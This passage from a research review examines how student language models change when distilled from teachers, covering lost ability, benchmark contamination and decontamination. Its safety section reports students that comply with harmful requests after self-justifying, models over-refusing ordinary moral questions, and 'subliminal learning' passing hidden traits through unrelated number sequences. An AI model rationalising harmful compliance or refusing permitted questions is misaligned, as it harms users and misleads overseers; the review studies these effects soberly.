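Qwen students lost ability even when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, which were stronger than they were, so copying a weaker teacher's level cannot explain all the losses. Across all pairs of models, weaker teachers tended to cause larger losses, but a line fitted to the results predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally able. Much of the trend came from the Llama models, which were poor at mathematics and harmed most of their students.

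The probability a student model assigned to a text was a poor predictor of how much training on that text damaged the student. Lists of three-digit numbers written by Llama-8B were less probable under the student models than Llama-8B's chat answers, yet training on the lists did much less harm. This is evidence against another possible explanation of the damage, that very improbable text forces large, erratic changes to the student's parameters.

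A third possibility was that the training had just added noise to the parameters, which should hurt the student everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained the student on a mix of its own text, labelled "mode A", and the teacher's text, labelled "mode B". The student then did badly at mathematics when the prompt mentioned mode B but as well as before when it mentioned mode A, so it had not lost the ability.

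The best evidence for the reasoning-style explanation is how easily students recovered. The researchers briefly trained students that had learned from Llama-8B on chat answers the students had generated before the imitation. These answers were unrelated to the benchmarks, but most students quickly regained their mathematics scores. A few chat answers can't teach olympiad mathematics, so the students must have kept the ability.

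Other tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers started a damaged Qwen student's reply with part of an answer by the original Qwen, the student's score rose much faster than a Llama model's did with the same help. They also trained two Qwen3 models on another model's answers without reasoning traces, then turned reasoning on for the test. These students kept their ability, presumably because the training did not alter how they reason in their traces.

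Some results don't fit this explanation neatly. When the researchers trained all the parameters of Llama-70B instead of using LoRA, the damage appeared under both labels, and training the model on its own text did not fully repair it. With 64 attempts per olympiad problem, a damaged Qwen student came closer to the original model but still performed worse. "Style" must also mean more than tone, because students trained on their own answers rewritten in pirate talk lost little except on instruction following.

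#### Who wrote the text

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* provides a better-controlled test. GPT-4.1 and the student, Qwen3.5-4B, each rewrote the same GPT-4.1 answers, so the content of the two training sets was nearly the same. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites lowered the student's GPQA score more than training on its own rewrites did. Rewrites by the stronger Sonnet-5 also lowered the score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger Qwen model, preserved it about as well as the student's own did.

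In a second experiment, Qwen3-32B learned from text that Claude Opus had written from a particular philosophical viewpoint, and its GPQA score fell. Mixing in Qwen3-32B's own answers to unrelated instructions recovered most of the loss. Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not, so the added examples had to resemble the student's own writing as well as being ordinary and varied.

A student that copies short chat answers might fail at mathematics partly because it stops writing out its working. In *InstructReplay* (2026), researchers fine-tuned three chat models on 9,600 short factual questions and answers. The median reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20, and the median MATH-500 solution from 242 to 42. Across 60 models trained this way, those whose replies shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy. MMLU scores, which are based on the probability of each option,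 fell far less. This was factual training, not imitation of a stronger model, but it produced the same contrast between mathematics and MMLU.

Students can take over the structure of a teacher's reasoning as well as its length. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) measured how often Qwen3-8B backtracked in chemistry solutions before and after SFT on 40,000 solutions written by Kimi K3. Before training, the student backtracked in every sampled solution, on average 11.9 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate was 0.23 in the training solutions and 0.27 in the student's solutions after SFT. Kimi K3 had been shown the correct product and told to be concise, so the student may have copied a style that came from the prompt rather than the teacher's usual style.

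Whether the new style helps depends on the task. *ReJump* (2025) found that distilled models explored, checked and overthought more than their base models. This could lower their scores on MATH-500 but raise them on the Game of 24, a card game where trying many combinations helps.

#### Dividing the writing between two models

If an unfamiliar style causes the damage, a developer could have the teacher supply the solution and the student supply the phrasing. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and Qwen3-8B, already a fully trained reasoning model, as the student. The student wrote the final answer and connecting phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher wrote the steps that solved the problem. Each model produced up to 20 tokens at a time, and a small classifier cut the text where it switched from one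 kind of writing to the other.

They compared this method with other ways of sharing the work, using 80,000 programming examples and up to nine passes. Scores are in per cent:

| Training text | LiveCodeBench-V5 | OJBench (programming) | GPQA | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 18.8 | 60.2 | 76.7 |
| All by the teacher | 41.3 | 8.7 | 55.8 | 76.9 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9 | 12.5 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
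| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 14.0 | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| All by the student, who saw the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 14.2 | 60.6 | 72.0 |
| Teacher's steps, student's phrasing | 62.9 | 25.4 | 59.3 | 80.4 |

Ordinary imitation of a much larger model made the student worse at programming, even though programming was the subject it was imitating. Dividing the writing made the student better at programming instead, and the method also worked with DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model as teachers.

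The GPQA results fit the reasoning-style explanation well. The score fell by four to six points when the teacher wrote all the reasoning and stayed within a point when the student wrote the reasoning or its phrasing. The programming results fit less well, because the lowest LiveCodeBench score came from the student's own reasoning followed by the teacher's answer, and even text written entirely by the student lowered the score somewhat. On AIME24, the teacher's reasoning did not lower the score. Style is therefore one of several causes, and it seems to matter most for students that already have a practised way of reasoning. Huang and colleagues think that learning a teacher's style is usually harmless for a plain pretrained model.

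### Tracing sentences to the teacher or the base model

A student might copy its teacher on familiar problems but return to its old habits on new ones. To find out, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, had distilled models solve new problems and then fed each solution back through three models: the distilled student, its teacher and the student as it was before distillation. For each sentence, they calculated the probability that each model gave it in that context. They averaged over the sentence's n tokens so that long sentences would not automatically look improbable:

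p(sentence) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

They then sorted the sentences by comparing the three probabilities. These invented examples show the four types:

| Type | Before distillation | Teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Student | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Boosted | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.85 |

A boosted sentence is one that both original models found about equally likely and that distillation made more likely.

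Liu and colleagues applied this method to two students of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to LIMO-v2, a larger model trained on only 800 examples. They tested the models on new problems from AIME24 and GPQA. On average, more than 70% of the sentences at each position were teacher or boosted sentences, so the students did not simply return to the way they wrote before they learned from the teacher. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a response, where the student analyses the question and plans its approach.

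For the two smaller students, correct solutions contained more teacher sentences and fewer boosted sentences than incorrect ones. In LIMO-v2, boosted sentences were more common in the later parts of correct solutions. Distillation can therefore strengthen habits the student already had, which may be bad ones in small students.

These findings are correlations. A student may write more like its teacher on problems it finds easy, in which case the teacher sentences would accompany success without causing it. The method also classifies a sentence only by its probability, so a stock phrase like "Let me check this" can count as a teacher sentence just as a new mathematical idea can. Although the problems were new, competition mathematics and science are familiar subjects for reasoning models, so the results provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of task.

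Liu and colleagues then used this finding to select training data. For each question, they trained the student on whichever of the teacher's answers contained the most teacher sentences. Compared with choosing an answer at random, this raised the average score on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points in four pairings of teacher and student. However, most of the gain may have come from longer answers. In the one pairing where they tried choosing the longest answer, it raised the average from 56.2 to 57.9, and choosing the answer with the most teacher sentences raised it to 58.7.

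A version trained on science questions is more relevant to transfer. In that version, the selection raised the GPQA score from 39.9 to 42.9 and the score on OlympiadBench, a mathematics test, from 44.0 to 48.0, but scores on the two AIME tests hardly changed.

Choosing the text least like the student's own does not necessarily contradict the advice to stay close to the student's style. Liu and colleagues chose among answers by one teacher, so they did not test whether a teacher with a more familiar style would have been better. Two of their students were also plain pretrained models with no practised reasoning style to disrupt.

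### Continuing a correct solution

Small students may fail simply because they can't carry out the steps they are copying. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li and colleagues gave students the first part of correct solutions and found, as described earlier, that larger students finished more of them successfully. Half of the 1,000 solutions were "robust", meaning that the smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, could handle them well, and half were "fragile", meaning that it could not. Solutions in the two halves were similar in length. Each student wrote four endings from each of the three starting points.

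The smallest student succeeded less often on fragile solutions than on robust ones, but the gap shrank as it saw more of the solution, from 66 percentage points when it saw the first quarter to 49 when it saw half and 23 when it saw three quarters. It could often do the final calculation but could not find the steps leading up to it. Brief training on its own earlier text would not help such a student, because it never had the ability to find those steps.

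The gap between robust and fragile solutions also shrank from 46 points for the smallest student to 14 for the 4B one, averaged over the starting points. Part of this is due to the design, because the smallest student's failures defined the fragile half. A larger student would narrow the gap even if it failed equally often on different solutions. Li and colleagues also do not report how often students succeeded without any of the solution, so it is unclear how much the teacher's text helped. They tested the students before distillation, so the audit measures whether a student could follow the text, not what it would learn from it.

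To connect the audit to training, Li and colleagues compared SFT on the recorded tokens with reverse KL, which uses all the teacher's probabilities. At each token, both methods push the student's scores for the possible next tokens in some direction. If θ is the angle between the two directions, the conflict between the methods is

C = (1 − cos θ) ÷ 2

which is 0 when they agree and 1 when they are opposed. With an 8B teacher, the rank correlation between conflict and successful continuation was −0.52 for the 0.6B student, −0.35 for the 1.7B student and −0.08 for the 4B student. For small students, then, the solutions that were hard to continue tended to be those where the recorded token and the teacher's full probabilities pulled in different directions. Conflict added only a little to what simpler measures could predict. The solution's length and the student's initial success explained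 60% of the variation in recovery, and adding conflict raised this to 65%.

Switching from SFT to reverse KL raised scores on the StepHard test by 15.8 points when students trained on fragile solutions and by 8.8 points when they trained on more stable ones. This suggests that the teacher's probabilities are most useful where its text alone is hard to follow. The evidence that larger students benefit less is weaker. Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of the two smaller students but used LoRA for the 4B and 8B ones, so the training method may explain some of the difference. The smallest student's 3.7-point gain in programming is also only six of 164 problems.

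### Safety and other traits

Student models can also change in ways that capability benchmarks don't measure. In a 2023 study, imitating ChatGPT made students less toxic because they copied its refusals. Training on reasoning traces can have the opposite effect.

Ren and colleagues tested their student models on HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful requests, before and after training them on mathematics. Students trained on full reasoning traces complied much more often than their base models did, while students trained on the same problems and solutions without the traces changed much less. The base models often refused briefly. After training on traces, a student's response might begin with a warning, justify the request as "for educational purposes" and then give the harmful details with caveats.

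Automatic detectors found such self-justification in 67.3% of replies after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them and 6.3% before any training. During training with traces, its frequency closely tracked the rate of harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.98. A correlation across a single training run can't establish cause, and longer replies are more likely to contain the phrases the detectors flag. But the comparison with and without traces does show that the traces mattered. Ren and colleagues suggest that the student learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, including its own reluctance. If so, the habit that helped it solve unfamiliar problems also weakened its refusals. The student did not need to see the teacher answer a harmful request, since all the training problems were mathematical.

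#### Comparing released models

The effects on other traits are less uniform. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared released reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters with ordinary chat models. They separated models trained by SFT on a curated set of traces (the s1.1 series) from DeepSeek's students of R1, which they called distilled. Both groups learned by imitating written reasoning. The table gives averages in per cent:

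| Measure | Chat models | SFT | Distilled | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 | 31.4 |
| Stereotyped replies, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 14.4 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 52.5 | 53.3 |
| Refusals of ordinary moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 | 15.8 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 8.2 | 16.7 |

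The SFT and distilled models differed at least as much from each other as from the RL models. The SFT models became far more toxic, while the distilled models' toxicity hardly changed. When asked about events they could not have known about, the SFT models refused most questions and the distilled models refused very few. Distillation also improved privacy. When the prompt included examples of refusing to reveal personal details, the distilled models revealed them in 5% of cases, compared with 22% for the chat models and 83% for the SFT models.

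These figures don't isolate the effect of imitation. Kini and colleagues compared finished models that differed in their data and amount of training, with only three or four in each reasoning group. One of the RL models, DeepScaleR, was trained from a distilled model. The SFT models' rates of correct judgement and refusal on moral questions add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have counted as both.

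Kini and colleagues suggest that models lose desirable traits as their answers drift from those of the chat model. They measured this drift with KL divergence. For toxicity prompts with neutral instructions, it was 474 for the 1.5B SFT model and 357 for the distilled model of the same size. Yet toxicity rose by 24 points in the SFT group and by less than 3 in the distilled group, so the amount of drift is a poor guide to what has changed. KL divergence also adds up over all the tokens in a reply, so long reasoning traces inflate it.

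#### Traits hidden in unrelated text

A teacher model can sometimes pass on a trait through text that has no visible connection to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. They prompted a teacher to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to the trait. The trait carried over mainly when teacher and student shared the same base model.

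Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain how this can happen. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's internal representation of text can shift its behaviour. They calculated the effect of an instruction such as "You love cats" as

v = average over prompts of (representation with the instruction − representation with a neutral instruction)

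Adding the vector v to a model made it behave much as if it had received the instruction. Because v also slightly changed which numbers the model wrote, a student with the same base model could fit those numbers better by learning a similar vector, which also gave it the preference. When the researchers removed v from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Removing the learned vector from a trained student eliminated more than half of the preference.

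This explains why the trait rarely passes between different models, since the same vector does not have the same meaning in both. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors for particular traits made OLMo worse at predicting number sequences that Qwen had generated under the same instructions. Some traits also failed to spread between copies of one model. Qwen students did not learn a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and steering vectors for these animals also had no effect on Qwen.

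The effect may also depend on the training method. In Blank and colleagues' open models, it appeared when they used LoRA but not when they trained all the parameters. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also attributes the effect to LoRA, but the paper notes that it is reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

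Subliminal learning is therefore a risk mainly for developers who distil within their own model family, and less so for those who copy a rival's model. Abilities also pass most easily from teacher to student within the same family.

#### Censorship and financial reasoning

A commercial case is consistent with this. For *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that avoids politically sensitive topics. They work for CTGT, which sells financial models of this kind and so has an interest in showing that its models are free of censorship.

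One study used 152 pairs of questions, each matching a topic sensitive in China with a similar one elsewhere. For instance, DeepSeek's answer about the famine during the Great Leap Forward cited the weather and mismanagement and gave no death toll. Its answer about the Soviet famine in Ukraine cited Stalin, forced collectivisation and three to five million dead. Models from four American companies scored each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. On the 76 most political pairs, DeepSeek's answers to the sensitive questions scored 45.5 points higher than its answers to the matching ones. For the student, GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.4 points before training and −1.4 afterwards. The student also answered the question about the Great Leap Forward directly, citing collectivisation and inflated grain quotas.

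This is good evidence that a student trained on another company's model in one narrow subject need not pick up that model's political censorship. The student might still pick it up if the training text covered history or politics, where it would see the evasive answers themselves. The student may also have picked up very little of any kind from its teacher, since a second copy of GPT-OSS-120B, trained on its own corrected reasoning, improved just as much at finance as the copy trained on DeepSeek's.

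## Audits of the tests: contamination, decontamination and varied benchmarks

Most of the evidence so far is benchmark scores, and a student can get a high score without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a school mathematics test asks how much Janet earns in a day if her ducks lay 16 eggs, she uses seven and she sells the rest for $2 each. A student that trained on this question and its solution can answer $18 from memory and still fail when the ducks lay 23 eggs.

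### How test answers reach a student

Contamination reaches the student most directly through the prompts. If a developer's collection of questions includes test items, the teacher writes solutions to them and the student trains on those solutions. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, added half the questions from six mathematics and science tests to a student's SFT data, with reasoning written by a stronger model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then averaged 47.2% on the six tests, compared with 38.4% after SFT on clean data alone. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was 7.4 points. Checks for signs of memorised text in the finished model often failed to detect the leak, especially after further training.

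A developer can also leak test items by accident when asking a teacher to invent questions, because the teacher may reproduce some that it saw in its own training. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises that text-davinci-003 produced in this way. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that it contains reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems. One is to write a program that adds up the numbers from 1 to n. Some of the overlap may be coincidence, since any teacher might invent an exercise that simple, but the effect on the score is the same. CodeAlpaca supplied the programming answers that raised LLaMA 13B's HumanEval score in the 2023 experiments by Wang, Ivison and colleagues. The gain was about nine problems, so the 21 overlapping ones could account for all of it.

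A student can gain knowledge of a test even when its training text looks nothing like the test. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the questions and answers of GPQA, the graduate-level science test. They then trained a student, a two-layer version of the 2018 language model BERT, to match the teacher's output probabilities on 20,000 medical exam questions. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA, close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1. With ordinary training on medical questions, it scored 25.8%, no better than guessing. Medical knowledge can't explain the result, because the student taught by the contaminated teacher still scored 50% when the researchers replaced every answer option in the medical questions with the same string of a's.

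An imitator that sees only text picks up much less. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma teachers on GPQA and had them answer everyday instructions. Four students from the same two families trained on these answers, and their average GPQA score rose from 26.3% to 31.1%. The smallest student gained nothing from the answers of a teacher that had not trained on GPQA. When the teachers wrote only sequences of numbers, the smallest student gained 3.5 points, but 2.0 of those points also appeared when the teacher had not trained on GPQA. A five-point gain on this test is ten questions, and all the students scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The leak through text is therefore probably real but small, and the experiment did not test teachers and students from different families.

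Finally, a developer can fit a student to a test without leaking any of its text, by using test scores to choose the data, the teacher or the training settings. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, count this as contamination too. Suppose a developer trains 20 students on different teachers' answers, and each student has a 50% chance of solving any question on a 30-question test. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 67% on average. On a 500-question test, the best would average about 54%. A developer who reports the best student's score on the same test will credit its teacher with a gain that is due to chance. Decontamination can't fix this, because the training data contains no test text to remove.

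### Removing test items from the data

To decontaminate a dataset, a developer compares its examples with the test items and deletes the matches. The usual method looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4.

Janet's ducks come from GSM8K, and Yang and colleagues give a paraphrase of the original question that this method misses. Two fragments show why:

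| Original | Paraphrase | Longest shared run |
|---|---|---|
| Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day | Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day | 2 words |
| bakes muffins for her friends every day | bake muffins for her friends daily | 4 words |

The two versions of the full question share no run longer than four words, and their longest shared string has about 25 characters. A filter that looks for shared runs of 10 or 13 words would miss the paraphrase. A four-word filter would catch it, but would also delete every training example that contains "at the farmers' market". Even long runs can produce false matches. For instance, two different questions about group theory may have the same four answer options.

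Similarity search compares meanings instead of words. A separate model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The developer deletes any training example whose similarity to a test item exceeds a threshold. This catches many paraphrases, but no single threshold works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.8 suited questions on abstract algebra, which all resemble one another, but missed paraphrases in sociology. At 0.4, the search flagged many algebra questions that were not paraphrases. One of the two embedding models they tried also failed almost completely on paraphrases in Chinese.

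Their own method uses similarity search to find the k training examples closest to each test item, then has a strong model such as GPT-4 judge whether each example is a reworded version of the item. They compared the methods by F1 score, which is 1 when a method finds every true match and flags nothing else. On paraphrases and translations from three MMLU subjects, the judge scored at least 0.94 and a 10-gram filter scored 0. This test was fairly easy for the judge because the pairs it had to reject were random.

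To see how much a missed paraphrase matters, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on reworded versions of whole tests that a 10-gram filter could not detect:

| Test | Model | Before | After training on the reworded test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | Llama-2-13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-2-13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama-13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

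GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. These are extreme cases, because the training data covered every test item and, at least for MMLU, training made 16 passes through the data.

A larger audit suggests that the usual filters also miss most duplicates in practice. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish. It found duplicates in content for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. It then applied several developers' published filters to these duplicates. The best filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

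When the researchers checked the 100 closest matches in each dataset, they found duplicates for 76% of the CodeForces problems, but only 28% had a duplicate as their closest match. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in CodeAlpaca, so they may have undercounted. But Spiesberger and colleagues define duplicates broadly, including any training example that poses a more general version of the test problem or supplies its key idea. One MBPP exercise, for example, is to flatten a nested list. Any useful collection of programs will include that, so the 100% figure reflects how ordinary MBPP's exercises are as much as poor filtering.

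### What Qwen models had already seen

Many of the students in this report are Qwen models, and some had seen common mathematics tests before the imitation began. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, showed models the first 60% of each question and checked how often they completed the rest word for word. Figures are in per cent:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
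|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each one. In the same test on LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model, it answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues report similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3.

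Contamination helps to explain an odd result in reinforcement learning. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raises its score on MATH-500, while the same training does little for Llama or harms it. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only correct rewards brought steady gains. They conclude that random rewards only helped Qwen retrieve answers it remembered. But long decimal arithmetic is not much like MATH-500, so the word-for-word completions are better evidence of a leak than the reward experiment.

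Among the experiments in earlier sections, the leak matters most for those that measure a single student's gains in mathematics. Comparisons between two copies of the same Qwen model are safer because both copies had memorized the same data before the experiment, although one kind of training could still make a copy better at recalling it. Program-generated puzzles, such as the Sokoban grids of Lin, Sang and colleagues, are also less likely to have leaked.

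The arithmetic game in Ren and colleagues' experiment improved Qwen3-14B-Base at competition mathematics. The student probably learned to search and check, but its longer replies may also have given it more chance to recall problems it had seen. The gain equals about eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. The two Qwen2.5 models in the table could complete six and four of that test's questions from memory, and remembering a question does not guarantee remembering its answer. Recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain unless the larger Qwen3 model remembers much more. The game also raised the student's scores in science and programming. Repeating the test on a competition held after Qwen3's release would help settle whether recall contributed to the gain.

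Leaked questions can also make a loss of ability look worse than it is. If part of a base model's MATH-500 score comes from memorization, and imitation training disrupts what the model memorized, the score will fall even if the model reasons as well as before. Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests and, where possible, models from several families.

### New, altered and dated questions

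#### A newly written twin

One way to measure the effect of leakage is to write a new test that is as hard as the old one. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems meant to match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new test is no harder.

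Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The drop appeared in almost every version of Mistral's models and of Phi, a Microsoft family trained partly on text written by other models. The leading models of the time showed hardly any drop. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k, which suggests that its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama model 25 times its size.

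#### Altered problems

Altering existing problems takes less work than writing new ones. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new versions, as one would expect if the originals had leaked into the training data. GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

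In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two altered versions of each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. The original method still solves the simple version but not the hard one. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. The hard version also requires the second person chosen to sit between the other two, which happens a third as often, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes followed the old reasoning and answered 1/12.

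| Model | Original | Simple alteration | Hard alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B-CoT | 43.7 | 40.1 | 17.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B is a Llama-2 model trained to imitate GPT-3.5, using GPT-3.5's rewordings of problems from the training sets of MATH and GSM8K and its solutions to them. On the problems in the table that came from MATH's training set, it scored 32.3% before any alteration and 7.3% after a simple one. On those from the test set, it scored 5.2% before and 7.8% after. Its apparent skill at these hard problems therefore came mostly from memorizing the training problems. Imitation does not always have this result. NuminaMath-7B-CoT, which also trained on solutions that a stronger model had rewritten, fell only from 51.2% to 44.5%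 on the training problems.

The lower scores on the hard alterations are difficult to interpret because the alterations also make the problems harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to misuse of a remembered method.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes only the format of AIME problems. It rewrites them in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or alternating them with the words of another problem, and tells the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly coped, and Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Five open models, including DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, had average accuracy drops of up to 54% across the changes. This doesn't show that distilled models are more fragile, because the open models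 were probably also much smaller than the closed ones. The researchers also counted a reply as wrong if it reached 32,000 tokens, and a model that must first decode the question has fewer tokens left to solve it.

#### Dated questions

MathArena avoids old questions by testing models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place and flagging any model released after the competition. LiveCodeBench does the same for programming by recording when each contest problem appeared, so that testers can use only problems newer than the model. Using MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs that AIME 2024 questions had leaked into the training data of most leading models.

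Three dates matter when judging whether a test question is new to an imitation model: when its base model's pretraining data ends, when the developer collected the prompts, and when the teacher's training data ends. A question from early 2025 is too recent to be in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, but it may be in the training data of a teacher trained in 2026, whose outputs could then include the solution. Dated tests are also small, often only 30 or 40 questions, so their scores can vary a good deal by chance.

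### New questions inside the imitated domain

Questions that are new to a student can still be of a kind it was trained on. Suppose a developer trains a student on 50,000 competition problems after removing every trace of AIME. Next year's AIME will still consist of competition problems with whole-number answers. A high score on it would show that the student had learned competition mathematics and not just memorised old papers, but it would not measure the student's ability in law or programming.

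Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect in a student that imitated a stronger model's reasoning. They split MuSR, a set of murder-mystery puzzles, into two halves and generated new puzzles closely modelled on the first half. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning for the new puzzles. The student's accuracy rose from 66% to about 86% on the first half, and it rose just as much on the second half, although the training data contained no copies or rewordings of those puzzles. The student had learned how to solve this type of puzzle, so even a perfect decontamination filter would not have reduced its gain on the second half.

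On True Detective, another set of detective puzzles, the student's score stayed between 28% and 30%. Spiesberger and colleagues call gains limited to one benchmark *shallow generalization*. But guessing on True Detective gives about 24%, so that test may have been too hard to show a modest improvement. In programming, by contrast, training on reworded MBPP exercises raised the score on the unseen half of MBPP by 7 points and the score on HumanEval, a separate test, by 12. The researchers recommend reporting a related control test beside each benchmark and choosing a control test on which the model already scores well above chance.

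### What a varied suite must vary

To find where an imitation model fails, a test suite has to vary the subject, the difficulty, the format and the combination of skills. It should change one of these at a time where possible, so that a drop in score has only one likely cause. For instance, it should test new subjects in a format the student has practised, and introduce new formats with familiar problems. The suite must also test what the base model could already do, because the largest losses described in earlier sections were often in areas that the imitation data ignored, such as following instructions or reading other languages.

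A model's worst result matters as well as its typical one, because an average can hide a large drop. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) takes problems that a model always solves and changes them in seven ways, including rewording, new names, distracting details, typing errors and an added contradiction that makes the problem unsolvable. It counts the model as robust on a problem only if its largest drop is at most 10 percentage points. A model that lost nothing on six of the changes and 70 points on the seventh would fail this test, although its average drop would be only 10 points.

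An average over subjects can hide a loss in the same way. These scores, in per cent, are invented:

| Test | Base | Student | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 20 | 62 | 80 | 70% |
| Chained mathematics problems | 30 | 54 | 70 | 60% |
| Graduate-level science | 45 | 51 | 65 | 30% |
| Programming | 40 | 40 | 70 | 0% |
| Following instructions | 75 | 60 | 85 | −150% |
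| Reading in other languages | 66 | 51 | 74 | −188% |
| Average score | 46 | 53 | 74 | 25% |

The student's average score rose by 7 points, closing a quarter of the gap, although its score fell by 15 points on each of two tests. Averaging the share of the gap closed on each of the six tests instead gives −30%, which hides the gains in mathematics. The average score also depends on which tests the developer includes. Adding two more competition mathematics tests like the first would raise the average gain from 7 points to almost 16 without any change in the model.

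## Comparisons of released models on public and private benchmarks

Most of the students described so far were experimental models, and most of those were small. The models people use are larger and have gone through many stages of training, so imitation may affect them differently. We might expect a released model that learned from a rival's outputs to come close to the rival on familiar tests and fall further behind on unfamiliar ones. The obvious candidates are *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The strongest are Chinese, and American companies and officials accuse their developers of training them on American models' answers.

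### The accusations

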